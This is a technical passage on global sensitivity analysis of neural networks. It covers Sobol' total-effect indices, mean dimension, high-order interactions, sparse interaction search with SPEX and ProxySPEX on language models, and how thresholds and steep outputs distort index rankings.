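Hart and Gremaud estimate how far an index can move when the input density changes, without running the model again. They differentiate the index with respect to the density to find where a change would have the most effect. They then divide the input space into boxes and raise or lower the density in each box, choosing the changes that move the index most. They recompute the index from the existing runs, giving more weight to runs in boxes where the density has risen. The user can try several sizes of change, stopping when the reweighting makes the estimate too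 noisy.

That version changes the joint density, so it can also introduce dependence between inputs. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) keeps the inputs independent and changes only their individual distributions, with larger changes for the inputs whose distributions affect the index most.

The effect can be large even for $f = X_1 + X_2$ with independent inputs, both uniform between $-1$ and 1, where each input has a total-effect index of 0.5. Suppose each range is divided into four equal parts, and the density in each part can rise or fall by up to 50%. $X_2$'s index is lowest when probability moves towards the ends of the range for $X_1$ and towards the middle for $X_2$. The variances are then 0.458 and 0.208, and the indices are 0.69 and 0.31, although both inputs stay within their original ranges.

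Hart and Gremaud note that the ranking of the inputs can be stable even when the indices are not, so they also examine the indices relative to one another. An important limit for networks is that their method can only rescale the input density, which it assumes is positive throughout a box-shaped input space. It can't add combinations of values that the original distribution excludes, so it can't test how the indices would change if the network were given a new kind of image.

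## High-order interactions

A total-effect index adds up the variance of every term that contains an input, but it does not show how many other inputs those terms include, or which ones. Two very different functions can therefore have the same indices when inputs interact. Interactions can also make the indices very hard to estimate. We return to independent inputs to show both problems, then examine how much interaction trained networks contain.

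### Parity, AND and a product

Let each of the $d$ inputs be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $f = X_1 X_2 \cdots X_d$. This is the parity function, which outputs $+1$ if an even number of inputs are $-1$. Its only ANOVA term contains all $d$ inputs, so every first-order index is 0 and every total-effect index is 1. The total-effect indices are correct, because flipping any one input always flips the output. But they don't rank the inputs, and an input gets the same index whether it interacts with one other input or with nine.

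The mean dimension distinguishes these two cases, since it is 2 for a pair and 10 for ten bits, but it is only an average. Suppose one function of four inputs has its variance split equally among its four three-way interactions. Another has half its variance split equally among its six pairwise interactions and the other half in the four-way interaction. Both functions have first-order indices of 0, total-effect indices of 0.75 and a mean dimension of 3. The indices also don't show which inputs interact with each other. Every input has a total-effect index of 0.5 in both $X_1X_2 + X_3X_4$ and $X_1X_3 + X_2X_4$.

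The AND function outputs 1 if all $d$ bits are "on" and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 with probability $2^{-d}$, so its variance is $2^{-d}(1 - 2^{-d})$. Learning that bit $i$ is on doubles the average output, and learning that it is off lowers the average to 0, so the conditional average has variance $2^{-2d}$. If we know all the other bits instead, the output still varies only when they are all on. This happens with probability $2^{1-d}$, and the output is then a fair coin with variance 1/4. Hence

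$$S_i = \frac{1}{2^d - 1}, \qquad T_i = \frac{0.5}{1 - 2^{-d}}.$$

With ten bits, $S_i$ is about 0.001 and $T_i$ about 0.5. The variance is spread evenly over all 1,023 terms, so the ten main effects together account for 1% of it.

An estimate from a small sample will usually miss this. With ten bits, the output is 0 for all of 32 random inputs with probability 0.97. The estimated output variance is then zero, so the estimated index, which divides by it, is undefined. Software that replaced undefined values with zeros would show all ten inputs as irrelevant. The error formula for the Jansen estimator gives $\hat T_i$ a relative error of $\sqrt{(2^d - 1)/N}$, so the number of rows needed for the same relative error doubles with each extra bit.

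| Bits | $S_i$ | $T_i$ | Mean dimension | Chance that 32 inputs all return 0 | Rows for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.0001 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 2.58 | 0.36 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.97 | 102,300 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 10.00 | 0.99997 | 105 million |

A product of $d$ standard normal inputs is harder still. Like parity, it has a single term with all the variance, and $T_i = 1$ for every input. Redrawing $X_i$ changes the output by

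$$D = (X_i - X_i') \prod_{j \neq i} X_j.$$

The fourth power of a standard normal variable averages 3, and that of the difference of two averages 12, so $E[D^4] = 12 \cdot 3^{d-1}$, while $E[D^2] = 2$. With a known output variance of 1, the estimate then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat T_i) = \frac{3^d - 1}{N}.$$

For ten inputs, reaching a 10% error takes about 5.9 million pairs of evaluations. If the ten estimates share baseline points, adding them up to get the mean dimension gives a sum with seven times the variance it would have with separate points, based on Hoyt and Owen's formulas.

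Total-effect indices take many samples to estimate when the output hardly varies most of the time but is occasionally extreme. For example, the product of ten independent standard normal inputs has a standard deviation of 1, but half of its values are smaller than about 0.002 in absolute value. High interaction order alone does not increase the number of samples needed. For the parity of ten bits, or of a thousand, 100 pairs of model evaluations are enough to estimate an index with a 10% error.

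### Interactions in a digit classifier

Hoyt and Owen measured how far a digit-recognition network departs from additivity. They trained the network, which has one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, on 60,000 images. To make the pixels independent, they drew inputs from 13 product distributions: random black and white, random grey, each pixel's values across all images, and each pixel's values across the images of a single digit, for each of the ten digits. The table gives the range of the estimated mean dimension over the ten outputs, before and after the softmax.

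| Pixel values | Raw scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random black and white | 1.66–1.79 | 8.67–936 |
| Random grey | 1.61–1.71 | 5.61–4,109 |
| From all images | 1.70–1.90 | 3.43–8.77 |
| From images of one digit | 1.35–1.92 | 2.83–36.12 |

The mean dimensions of the raw scores rule out large high-order interactions. If the mean dimension is $M$, terms of order $k$ or more hold at most $(M-1)/(k-1)$ of the variance, because each has an order at least $k - 1$ above 1. With $M = 1.92$, interactions of 100 or more pixels hold less than 1% of the variance. With $M = 1.35$, the main effects hold at least 65%. The results are similar for all 13 distributions, although none produces realistic images.

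Functions other than networks can also have low values like these. Hoyt and Owen also estimated the mean dimension of the length of a vector of independent normal inputs. It was very close to 1 and mostly fell as they added inputs, so a function can depend on many equally important inputs and still be almost additive.

Most of the interaction in the probabilities comes from the softmax, and we can calculate how much exponentiation adds in a simple case. The exponential of a sum is a product of factors. Hoyt and Owen give the mean dimension of a product whose factors have means $\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$:

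$$\nu = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2/(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2)}{1 - \prod_j \mu_j^2/(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2)}.$$

Suppose the raw score is perfectly additive, with variance $V$, and each of many inputs contributes a small, normally distributed amount. The raw score has a mean dimension of 1, but for its exponential the formula gives

$$\nu \approx \frac{V}{1 - e^{-V}}.$$

The mean dimension is 1.6 for $V = 1$ and 4.1 for $V = 4$. If we double all the raw scores, the network still predicts the same class for every image, but $V$ rises from 4 to 16 and the mean dimension rises too. The size of the interactions in a probability therefore depends on both how confident the network is and how it combines pixels.

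A softmax also divides by the sum of the exponentials, which keeps the probability below 1, so the calculation applies best to classes that are nearly always improbable. The measurements fit this pattern. The probability of "0" had a mean dimension of 3.52 with pixel values from images of the digit 0, and 36.12 with pixel values from images of the digit 1, where the network should rarely favour "0". The raw score of "0" had a higher mean dimension with pixel values from images of 0 (1.92) than from images of 1 (1.48).

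Hoyt and Owen got the impossible estimates mentioned in the first section, 936 and 4,109, even with two million samples. This happened because the output barely varied, as with the AND function. A badly wrong estimate can also fall inside the permitted range, so the user should check the output variance before dividing by it.

The choice of output scale affects heatmaps as well as the mean dimension. With pixel values from images of 0, Hoyt and Owen's total-effect map for the probability of "0" had a bright spot just left of the centre that was missing from the first-order map. The same region was bright for the probabilities of "2" and "8", so it seems to help distinguish those digits from 0. The spot was much fainter on the raw scores. Raw scores are better for studying what evidence the network collects, because their indices are easier to interpret. If a decision depends on the probability,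 the indices should describe the probability, but the user then has to allow for more interaction and larger samples. Either way, a heatmap is hard to interpret unless its author states the scale.

### Architecture and activation functions

In two sets of experiments, Hahn and colleagues compared larger image classifiers on CIFAR-10, after converting the pixels to uncorrelated components as described in the previous section. They used the negative log-probability of the correct class as the output.

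| Network | Mean dimension | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.2 |
| *Second set:* ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 8.06 | 21.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.2 |

The small LeNet-5 has much less interaction than the deep networks. Among the ResNets, the mean dimension and the accuracy both rise up to 50 layers and then level off. The differences among the three deepest ResNets are too small to interpret, because the two results for ResNet-101 differ by 0.15. We also can't conclude that these networks have more interaction than the digit classifier, since the inputs and the output scale both differ. The remaining dependence between components also distorts the results by an unknown amount.

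Hahn and colleagues got more reliable figures from problems with independent inputs. One was the Ishigami function, a standard test case with three inputs and a mean dimension of 1.24:

$$\left(1 + 0.1\,X_3^4\right)\sin X_1 + 7\sin^2 X_2.$$

A small network trained on this function had an estimated mean dimension of 1.241, so it had learned roughly the right amount of interaction. The mean dimension was also computed for each unit inside the network, treating that unit as an output. It rose mainly at the activation functions. In the first layer it averaged about 1.01 before the ReLU and 1.19 after it.

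The activation function also affects how strongly inputs interact. In an untrained network with random weights and 200 independent inputs, the output had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU but only 1.05 with tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between $-1$ and 1. An example with two fair bits shows how this can happen. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(X_1 + X_2)$ is 2 if both bits are $+1$ and 0 otherwise, which is twice the AND function and has a mean dimension of 1.33. But $\tanh(X_1 + X_2)$ takes the values $\tanh 2$, 0 and $-\tanh 2$, which are proportional to the sum of the bits, so it has no interaction.

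Later layers can remove interactions that earlier ones created. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(X_1 + X_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-X_1 - X_2) = X_1 + X_2.$$

Both units have a mean dimension of 1.33, but their difference has a mean dimension of 1. In the Ishigami network with tanh, the second hidden layer also had a higher mean dimension than the output. A large interaction inside a network is therefore not evidence of an interaction in its predictions.

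### Interactions during training

On CIFAR-10, the mean dimension rose during training for all three architectures. Most of the interactions in LeNet-5 appeared in the early epochs (passes through the training data), while those in ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 appeared later. Hahn and colleagues saw a similar rise in a network that imitates a nuclear waste disposal simulation with 12 independent inputs. The network's mean dimension levelled off at about 2 after 40 epochs, when its prediction error also stopped falling.

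The number of parameters matters in a less obvious way. Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024), in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, studied the Boolean mean dimension, which is the mean dimension when all the inputs are independent fair bits. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of parities:

$$f(s) = \sum_u \hat f_u \prod_{i \in u} s_i.$$

Each ANOVA term is a parity multiplied by its weight $\hat f_u$, so its variance is $\hat f_u^2$. The Boolean mean dimension is the sum of the bits' total-effect indices. The user can estimate these indices by flipping each bit in random inputs, which requires access to the network but no data.

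Demyanenko and colleagues found that as they added parameters to a network, its Boolean mean dimension peaked near the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough parameters to fit all its training data. Test error often peaks there too, then falls as the network grows further, a pattern called double descent. The team derived the peak in Boolean mean dimension mathematically for the random-feature model, a two-layer network that trains only its second layer. They also observed it in experiments with a fully trained two-layer network on handwritten digits and with versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

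In the experiments with fully trained networks, Demyanenko and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of the digit images and 15% of the CIFAR-10 images, which makes the peaks in test error and Boolean mean dimension easier to see. In the random-feature model, they could see the peak in the Boolean mean dimension without label noise, even though the peak in test error was then less pronounced. They suggest using the Boolean mean dimension to detect overfitting when no test data are available.

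However, a network can have a low mean dimension and still predict poorly. In the mathematical analysis, the target was a linear rule with a mean dimension of 1. A very strong penalty on large weights lowered the network's mean dimension, but the network predicted poorly. Even with the best penalty, the mean dimension peaked as the network grew, while the test error fell steadily.

Demyanenko and colleagues mapped each pixel's contribution to the Boolean mean dimension for two-layer networks of four sizes trained on digit images. In the small and large networks, a few pixels contributed most, but in networks near the peak, the main contributions came from a large part of the image centre. So two networks trained on the same images can have quite different total-effect maps because they differ in size. Because the inputs were random bits, the maps describe how the networks behave on noise,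 which may differ from how they behave on real digits. Networks near the peak were also the easiest to fool by flipping randomly chosen pixels.

### Indices for pairs and larger sets

A user who wants to know which inputs act together needs an index for the set. *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) uses the second-order index for this purpose:

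$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid X_i, X_j])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} - S_i - S_j.$$

The second-order Sobol' index $S_{ij}$ is the share of variance due to the interaction between $X_i$ and $X_j$ alone. For $X_1X_2 + X_3X_4$, it is 0.5 for the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ and 0 for the other four pairs, so it shows which inputs interact with each other, which the total-effect indices do not. *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (2026) shows how to estimate it from an existing sample by comparing nearest neighbours, but such estimates quickly become less accurate as the number of inputs grows.

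The second-order index cannot detect interactions among three or more inputs. For the parity of ten bits, it is 0 for all 45 pairs. The biomechanics paper argues that a model cannot have many influential inputs, because all the indices add up to 1 and $d$ equally influential inputs can each contribute only $1/d$ of the variance. That is true of first-order indices, but in the parity function every first-order index is 0 even though flipping any bit changes the output.

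We can avoid this blind spot by adding up all the terms that contain both inputs, whatever else they contain. Let $T_{\{i,j\}}$ be the combined share of the terms that contain at least one of the two. The sum $T_i + T_j$ counts the terms with both inputs twice, so their weight is

$$W_{ij} = T_i + T_j - T_{\{i,j\}}.$$

The user can estimate it by redrawing $X_i$, then $X_j$, then both:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{E\big[(f(X) - f(X^{(i)}) - f(X^{(j)}) + f(X^{(ij)}))^2\big]}{4\,\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

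where the superscripts show which inputs have new values. If the effects of $X_i$ and $X_j$ simply add, the four outputs cancel.

| Function | $S_{ij}$ | $W_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten bits | 0 | 1 |
| AND of ten bits | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Four inputs, three-way interactions only | 0 | 0.50 |
| Four inputs, pairwise and four-way interactions | 0.08 | 0.58 |

The last two rows are the functions that have identical total-effect indices and mean dimensions.

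The drawback is that an 11 by 11 grid has 7,260 pairs, so estimating every $W_{ij}$ with $N = 32$ takes 236,224 evaluations instead of 3,904. Since $W_{ij}$ can't exceed $T_i - S_i$ or $T_j - S_j$, the user can estimate the individual indices first and skip every region whose $T_i$ and $S_i$ are nearly equal. If ten regions remain, checking all their pairs takes 1,440 more evaluations. The same approach works for larger sets, but a set of $k$ inputs needs $2^k$ outputs per row, or 1,024 for the parity of ten bits.

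These indices also require independent inputs. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) points out that high-order interactions become harder to distinguish from low-order ones as inputs become more correlated, and that when a model must use one or the other, which one it uses is arbitrary. In the extreme case, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical $\pm 1$ bits, so $X_1X_2$ is always 1. The three-way interaction $X_1X_2X_3$ then equals $X_3$ on every input that can occur, and no amount of data can determine whether the order is three or one.

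### Searching for a few large interactions

Random masks are independent by construction, so the order of an interaction between them is well defined. But a text of 100 words has 75 million sets of five words, and each set is a possible interaction. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few interactions are large, which avoids having to check them one by one.

Their opening example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, and so miss the double negative. In an idealised version, removing either word makes the review negative and removing both leaves it positive. The output is then the parity of two bits, so each word has a first-order index of 0 and a total-effect index of 1. The total-effect indices show that both words matter, but not that they interact with each other.

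SPEX keeps or removes each word with equal probability, so the model's output is again a weighted sum of parities, and the method searches for the large weights:

1. It runs the model on a specially chosen family of 256 masks. On these masks many parities coincide, so all the weights collapse into 256 sums. If only a few weights are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats the runs with some of the words switched, kept instead of removed or the reverse. A weight changes sign if an odd number of the words in its set are switched. The pattern of sign changes therefore identifies the set.
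3. It does the same with two other families of masks, and uses the weights already found to separate sums that contain more than one large weight.

In step 2, SPEX switches groups of words chosen according to an error-correcting code. Identifying sets of up to $t$ words among $n$ this way takes about $t \log_2 n$ repetitions, or about 50 for $t = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, whereas switching the words one at a time would take 1,000. The total for three families is about $3 \times 256 \times 50 = 38{,}400$ evaluations. The radial design with $N = 32$ takes 32,032 evaluations for the same 1,000 words and gives only the total-effect indices.

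The total-effect indices can also be computed from the weights. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) list formulas that convert the weights into many attribution scores. One of these scores, the influence of an input, is the sum of the squared weights of all sets that contain it. Dividing the influence by the output variance gives the total-effect index. Both papers evaluate the fitted sum by how much of the output variance it explains over random masks. If it explains 90% and its weights are accurate, the missing terms can add at most 0.1 to any index.

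Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about texts, using small language models. It explained the outputs up to 20% better than methods that score single words or sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. In another example, a model gave the wrong answer to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX found that two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards its mistake, which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

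### What the search assumes

SPEX can fail if the output is not sparse, meaning that many weights are of similar size. Whether the output is sparse depends partly on how we write the function. The AND of ten words is a single interaction when written as a logical rule, but it has 1,023 nonconstant terms of equal size when written as a sum of parities. Any 200 of them would explain only 20% of the variance. The parity of ten words has a single weight, but with $t = 5$ the search is designed for sets of at most about five words.

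*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites a method that searches for AND interactions directly, with complexity that grows as $nK \log n$ if $K$ interactions are large. According to Kang and colleagues, this method fails in practice because it amplifies noise. The weight of an AND interaction among $k$ words is a sum of $2^k$ outputs with alternating signs, so independent errors accumulate, whereas a parity weight is an average over all masks. They recommend finding the parity weights first and then converting them to AND weights.

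Recent tests on language models mostly support the assumption of sparsity. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) ranked interactions by strength in models such as Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, and found that a few were strong and most were near zero. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) used the strongest 3–5% of interactions to closely reproduce a model's outputs on all masked versions of a prompt. That can still be a large number, since 5% of all the interactions among 20 words is more than 50,000.

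ProxySPEX adds a second assumption, that large interactions contain smaller ones that are also large. If "never", "fails" and "impress" interact strongly, for example, then some pairs of these words should too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples each from film reviews and image captions. They took the sets with the largest weights, removed one input at a time, and counted how often the smaller set was also among them. The average was above 80%. But a purely additive function would score 100% on this test, because removing the only input in a set leaves the constant term, so the high average is weaker evidence about large interactions than it seems.

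Because of the hierarchy, ProxySPEX can search with fewer runs of the model than SPEX. It runs the model on random masks and fits boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones) to the outputs. It then calculates the trees' parity weights exactly, which takes no further runs, and keeps the largest. About 200 weights were enough in the tests. With Butler and colleagues' settings, an input with 100 parts would take between 1,300 and 5,300 runs, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX. They report equally good explanations with about a tenth of the runs, though the total running time fell only by a factor of three to five.

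With these smaller budgets, SPEX usually did no better than a linear model at finding influential inputs, while ProxySPEX did better on all four data sets. Both methods remove half of the input on average, so they find the interactions that matter in heavily cut text, which may differ from those that matter in the full text. The 2021 text experiments had the same problem.

Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block. They switched off random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded its accuracy on 120 history questions. With 5,000 subsets, this took about two and a half hours on one processor. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variance in the last layers than in the first. When Butler and colleagues used the results to decide which heads to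 keep, the pruned model was more accurate on new questions than one pruned with a linear model.

ProxySPEX does badly when interactions have no hierarchy. Butler and colleagues simulated a function with ten random five-way parities and no smaller terms, and ProxySPEX's trees approximated it poorly. A decision tree grows by choosing the input that most reduces the error at each step, and for a parity no single input reduces it. The trees depend on the same signal as first-order indices, so they can miss an interaction whose inputs all have total-effect indices well above zero. A user can detect such a miss by estimating a few total-effect indices directly and comparing them with those calculated from the trees.

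## Jumps and steep thresholds

A bank's network may compute a credit score that changes smoothly with every field on the form, but the decision to approve or decline flips when the score crosses a threshold. The decision is therefore a function with a jump, and so is the label an image classifier outputs.

The indices are still well defined when the output has a jump, because with independent inputs the ANOVA decomposition requires only finite output variance, not smoothness. Sampling can still estimate them. Costa and colleagues prove that their pick-freeze algorithm converges if the fourth moment of the output is finite.

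For a yes-or-no output, the total-effect index even becomes easier to interpret. Let the output be 1 with probability $p$, so that its variance is $p(1-p)$. Redrawing input $i$ either flips the output, which gives a squared change of 1, or leaves it alone. Hence

$$T_i = \frac{P(\text{redrawing } X_i \text{ flips the output})}{2p(1-p)}.$$

If the bank approves half of all applicants, a field's total-effect index is twice the share of decisions that would flip if we replaced each applicant's value for that field with the value from another applicant chosen at random.

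### A weighted sum with a threshold

The simplest function with a jump is 1 if $\theta \cdot x > 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $x$ contains $d$ independent standard normal inputs and the squares of the weights $\theta_j$ add up to 1. The weighted sum $\theta \cdot x$ is then standard normal, so the function equals 1 with probability $p = 1/2$ and its variance is $1/4$.

Two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$ have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Redrawing $x_j$ gives a new weighted sum whose correlation with the old one is $1 - \theta_j^2$, so

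$$T_j = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(1 - \theta_j^2).$$

For the first-order index, we compare two inputs that share only $x_j$. Their weighted sums have correlation $\theta_j^2$, and the same argument gives

$$S_j = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\theta_j^2) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\theta_j^2).$$

With two equal weights, each input has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total-effect index of 2/3, so the mean dimension is 4/3. *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2019) starts from the same probabilities, but the preprint gives the mean dimension as $(2/\pi)\sum_j \arcsin|\theta_j|$. For two equal weights that formula equals 1, the value for an additive function. The function is not additive, because the effect of raising $x_1$ depends on whether $x_2$ has already pushed the sum over the threshold.

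With 100 equal weights, the first-order indices add up to 0.64 and the total-effect indices to 9.0. Without the threshold, both sums would be 1. Main effects still account for most of the variance, but the remaining 36% lies in interactions with an average order of about 23.

### The flattened ranking

For small weights, $\arccos(1 - \theta_j^2)$ is close to $\sqrt{2}\,|\theta_j|$, so

$$T_j \approx 0.90\,|\theta_j|.$$

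For the weighted sum, the total-effect index of input $j$ is $\theta_j^2$. If one weight is ten times another, the ratio of their indices is 100:1 before the threshold and about 10:1 after it. The order of the inputs stays the same.

This is because a flip always changes the output by 1, however small the change in the weighted sum that caused it. A small change rarely causes a flip, since the sum must already be close to the threshold, and the chance of this is proportional to the size of the change. The variance from flips is therefore also proportional to the size of the change, whereas without a threshold it depends on the square of the change.

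*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2018) estimated the indices for a weighted sum of four standard normal inputs with a threshold of 16, which the sum exceeds only 1.4% of the time. The table compares the paper's total-effect estimates with the exact values for the sum itself and for a threshold of 0.

| Weight | No threshold | Threshold 0 | Threshold 16 |
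|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| −6 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.86 |

The ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero indices falls from 36 to 6.4 and then to 4.7. The unused input's index is still zero, so the index still reliably identifies inputs that don't affect a decision. Someone who reads the last column as a measure of how heavily the formula weights each input would greatly overrate the first input.

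Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, give exact formulas for any threshold, using bivariate normal probabilities. They note that as the event becomes rarer, first-order indices fall and total-effect indices rise, because high-order interactions come to dominate the variance.

Flattening also affects groups of inputs. For a group $u$, the index is $(2/\pi)\arccos(1 - \sum_{j \in u}\theta_j^2)$. Half of the 100 equally weighted inputs have a combined index of 0.67, although their individual indices add up to 4.5. The sum is a valid upper limit, but it is useless here because no index can exceed 1. A user who wants to delete many inputs should therefore redraw them all at once.

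A jump also makes small indices harder to estimate. Redrawing one of the 100 inputs flips the output only 4.5% of the time. With $N = 32$, there is a 23% chance of seeing no flip, so about 23 of 100 equally important inputs would get an estimated index of zero. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 2,100 rows, compared with 200 for the weighted sum without a threshold. With the threshold, the relative error also grows as the index shrinks, because a smaller index means fewer flips.

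### Jumps and kinks with many inputs

Hoyt and Owen study ridge functions, which depend on the inputs only through one or a few weighted sums. With a single sum, $f(x) = g(\theta \cdot x)$. They assume standard normal inputs and examine how the mean dimension changes as the number of inputs grows.

Their first result is for Lipschitz functions, where the change in $g$ is never more than a constant $C$ times the change in its argument. Redrawing $x_j$ changes the weighted sum by an amount with mean square $2\theta_j^2$. Half the mean squared change in the output is therefore at most $C^2\theta_j^2$. Adding this up over all the inputs gives

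$$\text{mean dimension} \le \frac{C^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the output variance. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

A ReLU has a kink but no jump, and its $C$ is 1. If the kink is at 0, the variance is $1/2 - 1/(2\pi)$ and the bound is 2.93. With 134 million equally weighted inputs, Hoyt and Owen computed a mean dimension of 1.47, which is half the bound, because the bound uses a slope of 1 everywhere and the ReLU has that slope only with probability 1/2.

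For a jump at any fixed threshold, the mean dimension is provably at least a constant times $\sum_j |\theta_j|$, and its upper bound grows slightly faster than this sum. The sum is 1 if the function uses a single input and $\sqrt{d}$ if it weights all $d$ inputs equally. With a threshold of 0 and equal weights, the mean dimension is about $0.90\sqrt{d}$, or 25 for the 784 pixels of a digit image. A function that used just four of those pixels, weighted equally, would have a mean dimension of 1.84.

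A deep network's decision boundary is usually curved, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Hoyt and Owen sketch an extension that replaces $\theta$ with the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If that direction involves many inputs along much of the boundary, the mean dimension can again be comparable to $\sqrt{d}$. They leave open how widely their results hold for other functions.

A continuous output can also have a high mean dimension if it is nearly always zero. In one of Hoyt and Owen's examples, the output is nonzero only if the sum of $d$ inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, exceeds $d - 1$. With ten inputs, this happens once in 3.6 million cases. The mean dimension is 8.2 if the output jumps to 1 at the boundary and 7.7 if it rises from zero with a kink, so the difference between a jump and a kink hardly matters for such a rare event.

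### Steep but continuous outputs

Networks normally produce a continuous probability before anyone applies a threshold. To see when a continuous output behaves like a jump, let

$$f(x) = \Phi(k\,\theta \cdot x),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The number $k$ sets its steepness, and as $k$ grows the function approaches the step.

The indices again have an exact formula. $\Phi(k\,\theta \cdot x)$ is the probability that $k\,\theta \cdot x$ exceeds an independent standard normal noise term. The output is therefore the average, over the noise, of a step function with one extra input. Take two inputs whose weighted sums have correlation $\rho$, and give each its own noise term. The two quantities that now decide the steps have correlation $r\rho$, where $r = k^2/(1 + k^2)$. The covariance of the two outputs is thus $\arcsin(r\rho)/(2\pi)$.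 Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the output variance, and setting $\rho = 1 - \theta_j^2$ gives the variance explained by all the inputs except $x_j$. Hence

$$T_j = 1 - \frac{\arcsin\big(r(1 - \theta_j^2)\big)}{\arcsin(r)}.$$

The table gives the mean dimension for equal weights. The last column compares the indices of two inputs to the same function, with weights of 0.1 and 0.01.

| $k$ | Mean dimension, 100 inputs | Mean dimension, 10,000 inputs | Ratio of the two indices |
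|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 100 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 83 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 38 | 22 |
| Infinite (jump) | 9.0 | 90 | 10 |

For any finite $k$, the mean dimension stays bounded as the number of inputs grows, as the Lipschitz theorem requires, but the bound can be too high to be useful in practice. How the index scales with $\theta_j$ depends on $k|\theta_j|$, which is roughly how far redrawing $x_j$ moves the argument of $\Phi$. If $k|\theta_j|$ is well below 1, the curve is nearly straight over that distance and the index is proportional to $\theta_j^2$. If it is well above 1, redrawing $x_j$ can move the output from one end of the curve to the other, and the index is nearly proportional to $|\theta_j|$.

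A network can fall into this second case without any unusually large weight. Hoyt and Owen give the example of $\Phi(\sum_j x_j)$, where every input has a weight of 1. Scaling the weight vector to unit length gives $k = \sqrt{d}$, so the function gets steeper as $d$ grows. Its mean dimension grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, even though the function is continuous for every $d$. Scaling up a classifier's raw scores has a similar effect, as the softmax calculation in the previous section showed.

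### Gradient-based bounds

When a program can compute derivatives cheaply, as it can for most networks, users may prefer to bound the total-effect index instead of estimating it. The bound comes from the Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of a function of one variable by its mean squared slope:

$$T_j \le \frac{C_j}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\, E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right].$$

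The constant $C_j$ depends only on the input's distribution and is 1 for a standard normal. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) recommends the bound for screening inputs with little computation and gives an example with two normal inputs where it equals the index. For $X_1 + X_2$, both slopes are 1 and the variance is 2, so the bound and the index are both 1/2.

The slope of the step function is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it doesn't exist. A user who averaged squared slopes over random points would get a bound of zero for every input and conclude that none of them matters. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which requires the function to have a square-integrable weak derivative (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024, *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*). A weak derivative is a generalized slope that allows kinks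 but not jumps, so the bound applies to the raw scores of a ReLU network but not to its labels.

With a steep continuous output, the bound is valid but can be too large to be informative and hard to estimate from a sample. For $\Phi(k\,\theta \cdot x)$ with 100 equal weights, the bound is 0.049 at $k = 10$, close to the true index of 0.041. At $k = 1{,}000$ it is 4.5, although no index can exceed 1. At this $k$, the slope is substantial only when $|\theta \cdot x|$ is below about 0.003, which holds for 0.24% of inputs. A sample of 100 inputs therefore has a 79% chance of missing the steep region, and the estimated bound is then usually far below the true index of 0.09.

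Heredia and colleagues improve the inequality by weighting the squared slope according to the value of the input. The weighted version extends to heavy-tailed inputs, for which the ordinary version can fail, and it gave much tighter bounds in a flood model. Weighting doesn't help when the function is flat on both sides of a jump, because the weighted slope is still zero.

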